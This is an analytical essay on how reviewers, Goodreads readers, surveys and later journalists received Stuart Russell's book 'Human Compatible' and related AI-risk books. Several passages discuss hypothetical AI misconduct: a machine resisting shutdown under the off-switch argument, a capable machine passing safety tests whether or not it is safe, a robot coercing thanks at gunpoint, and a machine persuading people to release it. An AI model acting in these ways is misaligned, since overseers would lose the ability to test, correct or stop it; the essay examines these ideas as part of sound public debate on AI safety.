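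Russell could reply that his machines would consider everything people care about, including the distant future, so they would have to take it into account if enough people today want their descendants to remain independent and have a rich culture. This would offer some protection, but only if people form that wish before dependence on machines weakens it, and a machine that learns what people want can't be relied on to form it for them. Russell recognises that the remedy must be partly cultural, and he ends the book by asking how much autonomy people should keep. Vernon is right that Russell says little about what they should do with it.

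## Did the press read it mainly as a book about present technology?

The press mostly read *Human Compatible* as a book about machines that don't exist yet. In six reviews and columns, 51 of 78 paragraphs are mainly about superintelligence and how to control it, while 13 are mainly about the technology of 2019 or the years just after. Only five of those 13 are about harm.

### Counting the paragraphs

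Each paragraph counts toward the subject that takes up most of its words. "Present technology" covers AI systems and companies that existed in 2019 or that people expected within a few years, including surveillance, drones, job losses and social media. "Superintelligence and control" covers machines at or above human level, the danger they might pose, and Russell's ideas for making them safe. Everything else, such as Russell's career or his prose style, counts as "other matters". Headlines, captions and links don't count, and a bulleted list is part of the paragraph that introduces it.

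| Review | Present technology | Superintelligence and control | Other matters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbey, *Times Higher Education* | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Poole, *Spectator* | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Thornhill, *Financial Times* | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Dihal, *Physics Today* | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| The Next Web | 7 | 26 | 1 | 34 |
| Vernon, *Church Times* | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 51 | 14 | 78 |

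The sample is small, and The Next Web's review makes up almost half of it. Without that review, present technology gets 6 of 44 paragraphs and superintelligence gets 25. The sample also lacks the reviews in the *Guardian*, the *Times*, *Nature* and the *Wall Street Journal*, so it can't represent the whole press. The *Literary Review* lets non-subscribers read only the opening of Naughton's piece, which is about superintelligence.

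Seven paragraphs were hard to classify, and another reader might place them differently. They include two in which Thornhill compares companies to badly instructed machines. Moving all seven to the present technology category would raise its total to 20, about a quarter of the paragraphs.

Kirkus and Library Journal each gave the book one main paragraph, so counting sentences is a better guide to their emphasis. In Kirkus's twelve-sentence paragraph, present and near-term uses of AI take up only the opening phrase of one sentence. That phrase lists home robots for the elderly, tutoring for children, automated blackmail and autonomous weapons, and the rest of the sentence is about keeping humans in charge. Library Journal has four sentences, counting the verdict, and two are mainly about misuse.

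Reviewers often used present technology to show how far off superintelligence was. Poole begins by noting that the best machines beat people at chess and read some medical scans about as well as people do. He ends by hoping for a consumer version of the Berkeley Robot for the Elimination of Tedious Tasks, which according to Russell "has been folding piles of towels since 2011."

Five of The Next Web's seven paragraphs on present technology are about the limits of current methods. One paragraph about today's robots is also partly about the advances that would have to come next. It describes engineers teaching a robot to stand up by rewarding it for getting its head as far from the ground as possible. The engineers have to know what standing up is before they can design the reward. Russell wants a robot to discover for itself that standing up is useful, and he considers this ability the most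 important step towards human-level AI.

The five paragraphs about harm come from three reviews. Thornhill wrote two, one about the robot that cooks the cat and one about terrorists whose drones pick out people in police uniforms. The Next Web also has two, one about recommendation systems and one listing fake video, autonomous weapons and unemployment. After the list, it says that dealing with these problems doesn't remove the need to discuss superintelligence. Dihal wrote the fifth. She wanted more on present harms, so she evidently didn't think the book was about them.

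### How the book divides its pages

Russell writes in his preface that AI is important because it is "the dominant technology of the future," not because it is spreading rapidly through present-day life. He says that gaining access to much greater intelligence would be the biggest event in human history, and that the book's purpose is to explain why it might also be the last. The paperback's contents page is consistent with this focus on the future.

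| Part of the book | Pages | Share of main text |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, intelligence and future progress (chapters 1–3) | 102 | 40% |
| Misuses of AI (chapter 4) | 29 | 11% |
| The danger of superintelligence and the debate about it (chapters 5–6) | 39 | 15% |
| Russell's remedy (chapters 7–9) | 75 | 29% |
| Closing chapter (chapter 10) | 11 | 4% |

Superintelligence and control take up 65% of the paragraphs in the reviews, while the chapters on the danger and the remedy fill 45% of the book (114 of 256 pages). Most of the difference comes from reviewers skipping the long account of how intelligence works, which is hard to summarise and contains little to argue about.

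Reviewers also gave slightly less space to present harms than Russell did, with 6% of their paragraphs compared with 11% of his pages. Four more paragraphs would have closed that gap, so it isn't good evidence that they neglected the misuse chapter. But it counts against the idea that they presented a book about the future as one about the present.

### The two reviews that leaned towards the present

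Library Journal comes closest to treating the book as a comment on the technology of the day. Its reviewer, Jim Hahn, describes the subject as the "often overlooked critical perils of contemporary artificial intelligence" and calls the misuse chapter a "keystone." But Russell's main argument, including the gorilla problem, the King Midas problem and the off-switch argument, doesn't depend on that chapter.

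Hahn does connect the chapter to superintelligence. He describes autonomous weapons, digital surveillance and the automation of work as "harbingers" of a world in which superintelligent AI comes into conflict with humankind. These are mostly different problems from the danger Russell fears most, though "harbingers" makes them sound like its early stages. Drones that terrorists send to kill police officers pursue the objective their owners meant to give them, and better control over the drones would only make the terrorists more dangerous.

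Automation can similarly cause harm even when every machine does exactly what its owner intended, as when a machine does a clerk's job more cheaply and the clerk's wages fall. The Next Web quotes Russell's warning that machines could push wages below the poverty line for people unable to compete for the highly skilled jobs that remain.

Hahn was writing a very short notice for librarians, and he does begin with the possibility of AI getting out of control. But the book spends much longer on an argument about something else than on the chapter he praised.

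Gilbey's review in *Times Higher Education* leans towards the present in a different way. He puts superintelligence at the core of Russell's analysis, but his own worries are about money and politics. He says venture capital and other private funds are pouring into a "largely unregulated space," and the results may change human existence while the general population has "little control."

Control has a different meaning here than in Russell's subtitle. Gilbey asks whether the public has any say over the companies that build AI, while Russell mainly asks whether anyone, including those companies, could control the AI itself. A government could bring every AI laboratory under democratic supervision and still not know how to make a superintelligent machine safe. A company could also solve the technical problem and use its obedient machines against the public.

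Gilbey praises Russell for choosing a "well-argued middle ground," in which AI for medical diagnosis goes ahead while society thinks harder about autonomous weapons and "massive surveillance grids." That summarizes a policy on present uses of AI reasonably well, but Russell's proposal for the field is more radical. He writes in his first chapter that researchers will have to "tear out and replace part of the foundations" of their field, which would affect diagnostic systems as well as weapons.

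Gilbey ends by reporting that the solution to humanity losing its autonomy is likely to be "cultural, rather than technical." Russell says this about enfeeblement, which is why he cites Forster's story of people who can no longer look after themselves. Russell's answer to machines that pursue the wrong objective is technical, and Gilbey does mention his principles for beneficial machines. But Gilbey describes the cultural remedy as a response to "global AI that we have lost the ability to manage," which sounds like both dangers. His readers could easily conclude that education and public debate would be enough to keep a superintelligent machine under control.

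### Russell's present-day examples

Russell partly invites these readings. His first detailed example of AI going wrong is social media, which appears on the eighth page, before he names the standard model. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and could include the collapse of NATO and the European Union. He calls this "not bad for a few lines of code," though he admits that some humans helped.

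The example depends on an algorithm that can earn more clicks by changing its users than by learning what they already like. Suppose a user with moderate views clicks on 10% of moderate articles and 6% of extreme ones. After the algorithm shows them 30 extreme articles, their views shift and they click on 20% of further extreme articles. The algorithm has 100 articles to show. If it shows only moderate ones, it can expect 100 × 0.10 = 10 clicks. If it shows only extreme ones, it can expect 30 × 0.06 + 70 × 0.20 = 15.8 clicks.

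The numbers are invented, but they show how a user could become an extremist without anyone wanting it. The objective includes clicks but not the user's opinions, so the algorithm is free to alter them. Russell also has to assume that the algorithm counts later clicks. If it considered only the next click, it would always choose the moderate article, because 10% is better than 6%. Even when it counts later clicks, changing the user increases total clicks in this example only if the algorithm can show the user more than 42 articles.

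Russell doesn't say in this passage how much of the political damage came from algorithms and how much from people. The exact share matters less to his larger argument than the mechanism, because he uses the algorithms to show how a system can do harm that no one asked for.

His other present-day example is the fossil fuel industry, which isn't a computer. Thornhill reports that Russell sees the same fault in shareholder capitalism generally, because people have told corporations to maximise returns to shareholders and ignored other things they care about, such as the environment. Russell says of the fossil fuel industry that "it has won," and describes it as "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine" and even "a sort of a superintelligent entity."

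In one respect the oil companies are a better illustration than the social media algorithms, because they show some of the resistance to correction that the off-switch argument predicts. A company can hire lawyers and lobbyists when a government tries to change its incentives, while a simple click-maximising program has no way to stop its owner from rewriting it.

But the industry is also a confusing example because it is made up of people. Its managers can understand the damage, resign or support a carbon tax, and governments can restrict the industry or close parts of it, so it is too strong to say the industry has "won". Many readers will see it as a case of ordinary greed and weak regulation. They could agree with everything Russell says about oil companies without forming any opinion about superintelligent machines.

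Russell needs examples like these because there are no cases of a superintelligent machine going wrong. In both, people gave a system a fixed objective that left out something they cared about, and the system pursued that objective well enough to do serious damage. Russell warns of far worse outcomes in his fifth chapter. A more capable machine would find more ways to exploit the same kind of omission, and would be harder to correct afterwards.

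That makes social media, unlike terrorist drones, a small case of the control problem, but getting from there to the large case still depends on the off-switch argument.

Reviewers hardly mentioned recommendation systems, so they were unlikely to mistake that example for the book's subject. Of the eight press pieces, including the two trade reviews, only The Next Web's discusses them, near the end, to explain what a superintelligent machine with a fixed objective would do. Poole comes near the topic when he approves, in part of a sentence, of Russell's idea that everyone should have a right to "live in a largely true information environment."

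### Headlines and pictures

Editors usually write the headlines and choose the pictures, so these are better evidence of what editors thought would attract readers than of how reviewers understood the book.

The *Spectator* had the most alarming headline, "Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?" Poole does ask how worried people should be about either outcome, but he never returns to slavery, and the paperclip machine he describes would use people as raw material rather than enslave them. The line under the headline is closer to his argument, because it blames a "catastrophic misunderstanding." But it begins by claiming that machines "now save us from countless tedious tasks," while Poole thinks much of what companies call AI still depends on hidden human labour.

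The print edition of *Times Higher Education* used the headline "Hard thinking about software," which could also describe a book about ordinary programming. Online, the magazine used a picture captioned "robot and human," although Gilbey's text mentions robots only when naming Asimov's laws. The Next Web put a picture of a robot hand above its section on present and future threats. Such pictures can mislead readers about where the danger lies, because a machine doesn't need a body to make fake videos or choose what people read. But Russell also uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee, so it is harder to fault the picture editors for showing robots.

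The *Guardian* illustrated Sample's review with a photograph from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The picture fit the review, because Sample uses HAL, the film's computer, to explain why a machine might resist being switched off.

Other headlines were more restrained. Curio lists Waters's *Financial Times* review under the headline "can we keep control over a superintelligence?", which states Russell's subject more accurately than any other headline. *Physics Today* chose "Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?", which suits Dihal's scepticism. The *Literary Review* punned on the British comedy catchphrase "computer says no." None of these headlines is about surveillance, jobs or social media.

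The text of an article could be more extravagant than any headline. An NZ Herald feature that quotes Russell but doesn't review his book reports his admission that many breakthroughs are still needed, and remarks that the whole idea seems "bonkers." It then turns to Scott Phoenix, the founder of the AI company Vicarious, who asks readers to imagine a person who has read every document ever written and can think for 60,000 years in each second, nearly two trillion times as fast as an ordinary human.

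## What did readers outside the press make of it?

The largest record of what ordinary readers thought of *Human Compatible* is on the book review site Goodreads. By July 10, 2026, 5,121 people had rated the book there, with an average of 4.04 stars out of 5, and 605 had reviewed it. An earlier copy of the British edition's page, from January 23, has almost the same reviews, so Goodreads appears to pool ratings across editions.

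| Stars | January 23, 2026 | July 10, 2026 | Share in July (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,587 | 1,628 | 32% |
| 4 | 2,199 | 2,285 | 45% |
| 3 | 978 | 1,011 | 20% |
| 2 | 153 | 160 | 3% |
| 1 | 36 | 37 | 1% |
| Total | 4,953 | 5,121 | 100% |

People added 168 ratings in the 168 days between the two copies, or one a day. The average since publication is about two a day, so interest has slowed. In January, another 22,586 people had marked the book as one they wanted to read, more than four times as many as had rated it.

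No sales figures or bestseller rankings seem to be available. On NetGalley, a site that gives free copies to reviewers, librarians and booksellers, the publisher promoted the April 2020 paperback as a *Financial Times* best book of the year but did not call it a bestseller, which publishers usually mention when they can.

In *Human compatible book review*, Lovelace (2021) counted 169 reviews on Amazon's British site, many of them glowing, and 164 on its American site. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so British customers were much more likely to review the book. Most of the press reviews were British too.

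### What thirty readers wrote about

Goodreads displays 30 reviews of Russell's book on its first page. The table sorts those in the July copy by subject and shows how many predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Subject | Reviews | Before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of machines, or giving them the wrong objective | 19 | 13 |
| Mainly present harms | 2 | 1 |
| Only how well the book explains AI, or a brief verdict | 9 | 8 |

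Four of the 19 are borderline, because they mention aligning machines with human values or an "intelligence explosion" but say little about the danger. Even without them, half the sample discusses the control problem. Most of the nine in the last row are only a few sentences long, so they are poor evidence that their writers missed Russell's warning.

Michael Perkins comes closest to reading the book as a comment on present technology. Much of his very long review is about how AI works and what it may soon do, but the harms he describes at length are surveillance, propaganda, armed drones and lost jobs. Another reader, Cav, stopped about halfway through and gave the book one star, partly for its dry writing and partly in anger at a passage about correcting biased algorithms.

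Like the press, these readers made little use of Russell's two main illustrations. Alex Railean names both the gorilla and Midas problems, and Andreas names the gorilla problem. Railean dislikes the gorilla comparison because gorillas didn't produce humans. Russell uses the Midas problem to fill that gap in the argument.

Other readers replaced some of Russell's comparisons with their own. Matt compares giving a machine a goal to asking a djinn for a wish, which is very similar to Russell's Midas example. Wendelle writes that "we don't want to be pets," a short version of Russell's point about gorillas. Jen repeats his joke about the aliens and the out-of-office reply. Manny mentions the aliens but not the reply, and writes that people who really expected them would be "running around in small circles hyperventilating."

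Several readers agreed that AI could be dangerous but doubted Russell's remedy. Max thought it naive to expect every developer to adopt Russell's proposals, when a single rogue system could "wreak havoc." Manny wasn't sure he believed in the remedy, though he had seen nothing better. He became more worried after reading the philosopher John Rawls, a critic of utilitarianism, because Russell's machines would add up people's preferences much as a utilitarian does.

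Readers complained mostly about the writing or the lack of new ideas. Pablo gave the book two and a half stars and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* instead. Walter U. would give it four stars for readers new to the subject and two for those who had followed the field. Only Daniel Hageman expressed doubts about the argument that AI is dangerous, and his doubts were about analogies for an intelligence explosion.

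These reviewers are not typical of the public, or even of the book's readers. They chose a long book about controlling AI, and only about 12% of the people who rated it also wrote a review. Goodreads also decides which reviews appear first, and some of those are by people with thousands of followers. Jim calls himself "a computer guy," and Quinn Dougherty had studied AI as part of a computer science education. Others cite writers from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement already worried about AI. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on Russell's book lists a post about its publication whose title includes "reviews needed." Nobody knows how many people responded, but those who shared the movement's concerns about AI had a reason to post reviews.

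The two NetGalley members who commented on the paperback had different interests, but both praised Russell's explanations and his treatment of ethics, and neither mentioned extinction. One didn't know whether engineers could use Russell's ideas, but felt this wasn't really the point of the book.

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle chose *Human Compatible* as one of her top five in *The Best Economics Books of 2019*, an interview with Roell on the website Five Books. She compared badly programmed AI to hospitals that game their targets, and said that people have to give a machine an explicit objective, "because how else are you going to get them to do something." Coyle described the problem well but took for granted an assumption that Russell wants engineers to give up. He proposes leaving the machine unsure of what people want and having it ask.

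### A frightening idea that sounds normal

Unusually, much of Scott Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex is about how the book would affect other readers. He values it as an "artifact" whose existence is useful whatever its contents, because it proves that leading scientists think AI safety is worth a book. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served this purpose since 2014, but Bostrom is a philosopher, whereas Russell works on AI. By this standard, Alexander thinks the sixth chapter is the best, because in it Russell tells other well-known AI researchers that their objections are bad.

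Alexander also admires how ordinary Russell makes the danger sound. Russell starts with the badly chosen objectives of familiar systems such as Facebook before moving on to future machines, whereas Bostrom asked questions such as what would happen if a machine froze everyone so that it didn't count as killing them. Alexander imagines his mother nodding along and never sitting "bolt upright." He writes that Russell could report aliens landing on the White House lawn so calmly that people would find it interesting and then turn to the sports page.

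That is a doubtful compliment, since someone who turns to the sports page hasn't understood the news. Some Goodreads readers reacted as Alexander expected. Sebastian Gebski was pleased that the book didn't tell everyone they were doomed. Russell's calm tone made the book easier to accept, but it didn't comfort every reader. Liina found the book so upsetting that she could read it only in small doses, and Laurence, writing in Dutch, had little hope left that things would end well.

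Alexander thinks Russell's case requires people to believe less than Bostrom's does, because Russell doesn't assume that machines will improve themselves overnight or build swarms of tiny robots. Alexander also offers Russell a better reply to people who would keep a dangerous machine in a sealed box. Since Russell expects thousands of AI systems to be in use everywhere, Alexander says that boxing them all would be like trying to keep electricity in a box.

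He is also enthusiastic about Russell's remedy, and explains how it deals with wireheading, in which a machine seizes its reward instead of doing its job. Suppose a robot's reward is hearing its owner say "thank you." A weak robot gets thanked by taking out the rubbish, but a powerful one could get its reward faster by holding the owner at gunpoint and demanding a million thank-yous. Russell would have the robot treat "thank you" only as evidence that it had done what the owner wanted. Thanks given at gunpoint are no evidence of that, so the robot would gain nothing by the threat. A commenter under the review pointed out that this stops the machine from wireheading itself but may not stop it from wireheading the human. Thornhill raised the same worry in the *Financial Times* with his lever-pressing rats.

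### Alexander's quarrel with the misuse chapter

Alexander's main disagreement with Russell was about present harms. He thought deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, had done little damage in the couple of years they had been available. Commentators feared that a fake video of the president might start a nuclear war, but he couldn't see why a video was more likely to do so than a forged memo. He also thought the evidence didn't show that automation was destroying jobs.

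On biased algorithms, he argued that the best-known examples show only that nobody can satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. Suppose 60% of one group of borrowers would repay a loan and 40% of another would. Whether it used an algorithm or a human banker, a bank that could predict perfectly who would repay would approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, which looks unfair to the second. To approve half of each group instead, it would have to refuse some reliable borrowers in the first and lend to some unreliable ones in the second.

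Alexander is too dismissive about deepfakes. He treats pornography as the expected result of any new technology, which ignores the people whose faces appear in it, and two years was a short time in which to judge the harm. His objection about social media is more important, because social media is Russell's first detailed example of a wrong objective. Alexander cites a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and others in which YouTube's algorithm did not tend to radicalise viewers, though he notes that earlier versions of the algorithm may have been worse.

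He grants that a careful reader will see that Russell is aware of most of these objections, but thinks a less careful reader won't. Reviews on Goodreads lend his view some support. Manny, an otherwise attentive reader, reports Russell as saying it is "more or less certain" that social media caused the resurgence of fascism. Perkins repeats without question the passage about algorithms changing people's preferences. Some readers did ask for evidence. In one post listed on the forum's page about Russell's book, the writer asks whether there is any evidence that recommendation systems change what users prefer.

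Russell's larger argument doesn't depend on the algorithms having radicalised anyone. But readers who believed in the danger because of fascism on Facebook would no longer have a reason to if the claim about radicalisation turned out to be false. Alexander worries about this, and imagines people in 2040 refusing to listen to AI scientists because the same scientists had once panicked about deepfakes.

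Alexander takes the end of humanity seriously but objects to smaller claims as exaggerated. These positions are consistent, because evidence can already rule out a modest claim about the present while an extreme claim about the future remains open. He uses the weather as an example. San Francisco's forecast for the next day was 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and he thought runaway warming was more likely to boil the world within a century than the city was to reach 75 degrees the next day.

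Alexander then partly withdraws the complaint, joking that society never punishes people for being wrong, so the strategy probably has "no downsides." In the comments, Zack M. Davis replies that honesty does more than protect a writer's reputation, because readers who hear the evidence that really persuaded the writer can combine it with what else they know and decide for themselves. Alexander also admits that Russell may have had no strategy and may simply have described how a cautious scientist came to worry about AI.

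The comments contain flat disbelief, which the Goodreads sample lacks. Hyman Rosen called worry about superintelligence "100% bunk" and said a real machine would be so unlike anything people imagine that none of the work would apply. Another commenter replied with a story set in 2320, in which engineers finish a building-sized superintelligent computer without considering safety. Just before they turn it on, another team arrives with a box that bolts onto the side and makes the computer safe. Hardly anyone will find that believable. If safety has to be part of the design, researchers need to understand it before the design begins, even if that is centuries away. This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't address Rosen's doubt that anyone can yet tell which work will be useful.

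### Two readers who looked at themselves

Lovelace, a data scientist who helps to plan cycle networks, gave *Human Compatible* five out of five. It was the first book on AI he had read. His own software seemed harmless to him, but the book made him consider what it would be like to work on a technology meant to outdo people at more and more tasks. He was struck that AI researchers had become no more willing to discuss the consequences of success as they got closer to it. He also liked the humility of a machine that checks what people want, since even very intelligent people change their minds. He didn't think Russell's principles would remove every danger, because a rogue researcher could ignore them and a superintelligent machine might persuade people to release it.

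In *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matt Boyd asks why people should demand altruism from machines while allowing one another to be selfish. If the reason for restraining a clever machine is that it might pursue its own goals at everyone's expense, the same reason seems to apply to clever people and large companies.

One answer is that people are roughly equal in power, so laws and rivals can usually contain a selfish person, but nothing comparable would contain a superintelligent machine. That justifies a stricter standard for the machine, though Boyd still has a good point about very powerful people. Boyd's point also adds to Thornhill's doubt about whose preferences should count, because a machine that serves human preferences may serve selfish ones too.

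### What the public already thought

Many Americans were uneasy about advanced AI before Russell's book came out. The political scientist Baobao Zhang and her colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, and she and Allan Dafoe published the results in January 2019. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 of them to resemble the population in age, gender, race and education.

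In the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents about machines that could do almost every economically important task better than the median human, a lower bar than superintelligence. They report that 34% expected such machines to harm humanity on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad," an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Only 5% chose "extremely good," and 18% didn't know.

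Twelve per cent of American adults is about 30 million people, many thousands of times the number who have rated the book on Goodreads. So the idea that AI might end in extinction already had a far larger audience than Russell could hope to reach. However, respondents chose from answers supplied in the survey, and fewer might have mentioned extinction unprompted.

The American public also expected these machines much sooner than Russell did. The median respondent gave them a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, whereas Russell guessed that superintelligence might take around 80 years.

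More recent surveys used different questions, so they can't show how far opinion has moved. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, in which 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society. They could have been thinking of jobs, false information or extinction. An undated poll by the research company Public First was more directly about Russell's subject. Only 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to.

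## How have journalists and later reviewers used the argument since 2020?

In 2021 the BBC chose Russell to give the Reith Lectures, its annual series of radio talks. He was the first computer scientist to give them, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from CHAI, the research centre he founded at Berkeley. The lectures gave journalists a reason to return to the argument of *Human Compatible* two years after the first reviews.

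In BBC News' *Reith Lectures*, an interview with the technology correspondent Rory Cellan-Jones, Russell said his first drafts had been "much too pointy-headed." He rearranged them so that the first lecture introduced AI and the next three covered weapons, jobs and how to keep control. Weapons and jobs took up half the radio series, whereas in the book they share a chapter on misuse that fills about a ninth of the pages.

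### What journalists took from the lectures

Much of the coverage also tended to focus on the present. Two days before the first broadcast, the *Financial Times* published an article by Madhumita Murgia headlined "AI weapons pose threat to humanity, warns top scientist." Such weapons remain under their owners' control, so they aren't the "problem of control" in Russell's subtitle.

The *New Statesman* (2021) opened its radio review with a joke about spending the festive season contemplating "the extinction of the human race by robot overlords," and its longest paragraph was about social media. The reviewer repeated Russell's claim that algorithms make users more extreme to predict them better, and treated it as common knowledge, adding, "We've all witnessed the results." Scott Alexander had cited studies against that claim in his review of the book.

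In Church Times' *Radio review* (2021), the reviewer reported Russell's assurance that runaway machines were not imminent and also discussed social media. The same column covered a series about people looking for sperm donors online, and one couple's growing desperation led the reviewer to adapt Russell's definition of intelligence. If people are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their objectives, the reviewer suggested, perhaps they are stupid to the extent that they will do anything to achieve them. This idea is close to the King Midas problem.

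A socialist magazine came closer still. The summary in the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’* says that if the objectives are ill-considered, "the machine won't know that." Strictly speaking, a capable machine might know and carry on anyway, as in Russell's reply to Brooks.

The Herald's radio columnist was relieved to hear Russell say that general-purpose AI was a long way off, but less relieved by his story of Rutherford and Szilard. Russell said that the problem of releasing atomic energy went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours." That is too neat, because Szilard had thought of a chain reaction but had no element that would sustain one. Chemists discovered fission five years later, and the first reactor ran in 1942. Although the story is weak evidence that general-purpose AI would arrive overnight,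 it is good evidence that eminent scientists can be wrong when they call something impossible.

BBC News gave its interview with Russell the headline "AI and why people should be scared." Listeners could accurately quote him in support of either reassurance or alarm. He had asked for "a little bit of fear," of the sort people ought to have about the climate, not the fear that a laptop is about to murder someone. But when Cellan-Jones asked whether the world had reached a point of extreme danger, he answered, "I think so, yes." His reasons were that even simple algorithms can have a large effect when billions of them are running, and that general-purpose AI might well arrive within the lifetimes of people now living or of their children.

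The lecture on weapons drew a reply from a specialist, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus, in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*. He agreed that Russell was right to warn people, but doubted that small autonomous weapons belong in the same category as landmines or weapons of mass destruction, since people can abuse any weapon. He was more worried that AI would make it easier to militarise space, or to fight over resources at the poles and in the deep oceans. He also wanted experts in conflict and international law to play a bigger part in the debate. Russell's textbook, which reviewers in 2019 had treated as a reason to trust him about superintelligence, is a weaker reason to trust him about the laws of war.

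### The objections in *Prospect*

*Prospect* covered Melanie Mitchell's book in 2019 but apparently not Russell's. Its long 2021 essay on his lectures, *How dangerous is AI?*, is the most searching piece the lectures prompted. The essayist sees no particular reason to believe Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk about the dangers of AI, because neither is an expert, and credits Russell with avoiding both optimism and doom.

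The essay uses Bostrom's paperclip example, but a better one comes from Iyad Rahwan, who heads the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin. A machine told to sell more fertility treatment might encourage people to put off having children so that more of them need treatment later. Rahwan says only "a very villainous human" would think of this, while the people who built the machine might never know it was happening. A real company might give this instruction, unlike the one about paperclips. The harm also comes from changing what people do, as in Russell's account of social media.

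The essayist then cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who finds such stories illogical. In his view, they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but idiotic enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands what people want. David Leslie made the second objection in *Nature*, and the answer is again that a machine can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

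The point about testing is newer to this debate, and better. Engineers would learn a good deal from a weak machine that failed a test, but a test is informative only if the machine behaves during it as it will afterwards. A machine that fails is likely to be switched off, so by the off-switch argument a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to pass whether or not it is safe.

Prospect's essayist also asks why anyone would want all these abilities "in one general-purpose machine," and cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people need tools, not artificial humans. Russell's interview with the BBC contains a partial answer. He imagines asking for a new school and getting one within a week, from machines that obtain the permits, talk to the head teacher about the design and manage the construction. Separate tools could do each job, but someone would still have to decide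 what to do first and how the parts fit together. Russell thinks such decision-making is the biggest breakthrough still missing. Customers would also pay most for it, so companies are unlikely to build only tools.

### The reissue, and a critic who came back

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the following spring Russell signed two open letters. One asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The other, a single sentence, called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported his complaint to the *Times* that ministers favoured a light touch on the industry.

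Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain in September 2023, with a 26-page afterword on the developments of the previous four years. The afterword is more than twice as long as the book's closing chapter. CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) includes the publisher's description, which promises a future "coming sooner than we think" and machines that will "pursue our objectives, not theirs." The second phrase misrepresents the book, since Russell worries about objectives that people have given to machines. The description also still quotes the *Guardian*'s 2019 judgment that the book was the most important on AI "this year."

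Two months later Steven Poole, who had reviewed Russell's book for the *Spectator*, reviewed *The Machine Age*, by the economist Robert Skidelsky, for the same magazine. Skidelsky thinks a superintelligent machine is impossible because "science tells us that we cannot create such a being." Poole (2023), in *The balance of power between humans and machines*, answers, "No it doesn't." He argues that true AI doesn't exist yet, so the only science of it is preliminary work by the people trying to build it.

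This is a better argument than the one Poole used in 2019, when he said that calling an invention impossible had always been a bad bet. But if there is no settled science of superintelligence, Skidelsky can't use science to rule the danger out, and nobody can use it to show that the danger is real either.

Poole's examples had changed too. His review opens with two extremes from popular culture instead of paperclips. In the *Terminator* films, a computer system becomes sentient and tries to wipe out humanity with "time-travelling Austrian bodybuilders." In Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, machines called Minds do all the work while people enjoy art and extreme sports. Poole asks whether annihilation or luxury is coming.

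But the Minds are also far more powerful than the people they look after, who live well because the Minds are kind. A gorilla in a generously funded reserve is in much the same position. Since the people in Banks's utopia have permanently given up control, even this pleasant outcome may count as an existential risk too. In 2019, Mark Vernon feared that people who depended on machines would forget how to live, which would apply more to Banks's utopia than to the *Terminator*.

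### A harsher book

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded the research institute where they both work, and helped create the Rationalist community that Poole had read about in Tom Chivers's book. Russell thinks researchers can avoid disaster by building machines differently, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine safe, and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

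Lawson (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the website of a British journal for family doctors, which he edits. He found the thesis so melodramatic that he almost blushed to write it down, but he called the book "grimly persuasive." The argument that people would get only one attempt persuaded him. He explained that a machine that polices other machines would not help, because someone would have to make that one safe first.

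This is also their best reply to Pinker. Testing makes aircraft safer because investigators survive the crashes. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent machine kills the investigators, useful tests can only be done on weaker machines, and nobody can be sure the results will apply to the stronger one. But the reply assumes that the step from a weaker machine to an unstoppable one is large or hard to foresee. Lawson accepts this, writing that people have no idea where the threshold lies.

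He repeats the claim that AI systems are "grown" rather than built, and that nobody understands what goes on inside them. King Midas got what he asked for, but if engineers can't write an objective into a machine directly, the machine might pursue something nobody asked for, and wording the request more carefully wouldn't prevent that. Russell's remedy faces the same difficulty, as the Bayesian Investor blog argued in 2020.

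Unlike Lawson, who was convinced, Watkins (2025) is hostile in his *New Statesman* review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*. He says that Yudkowsky is "not a serious person," and spends much of the review on Yudkowsky's fan fiction, his admirers and his brother's death at 19. He concludes that Yudkowsky was really writing about his own fear of death. On the book's claim itself, he writes, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all."

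That sentence is a large concession. Someone who is terrified of flying may still be right that a particular wing is cracked, and we'd have to inspect the wing to find out. Watkins, citing the critic Frank Kermode, makes an interesting case about why people are drawn to stories of the end, but it would apply equally whether the prophecy was true or false.

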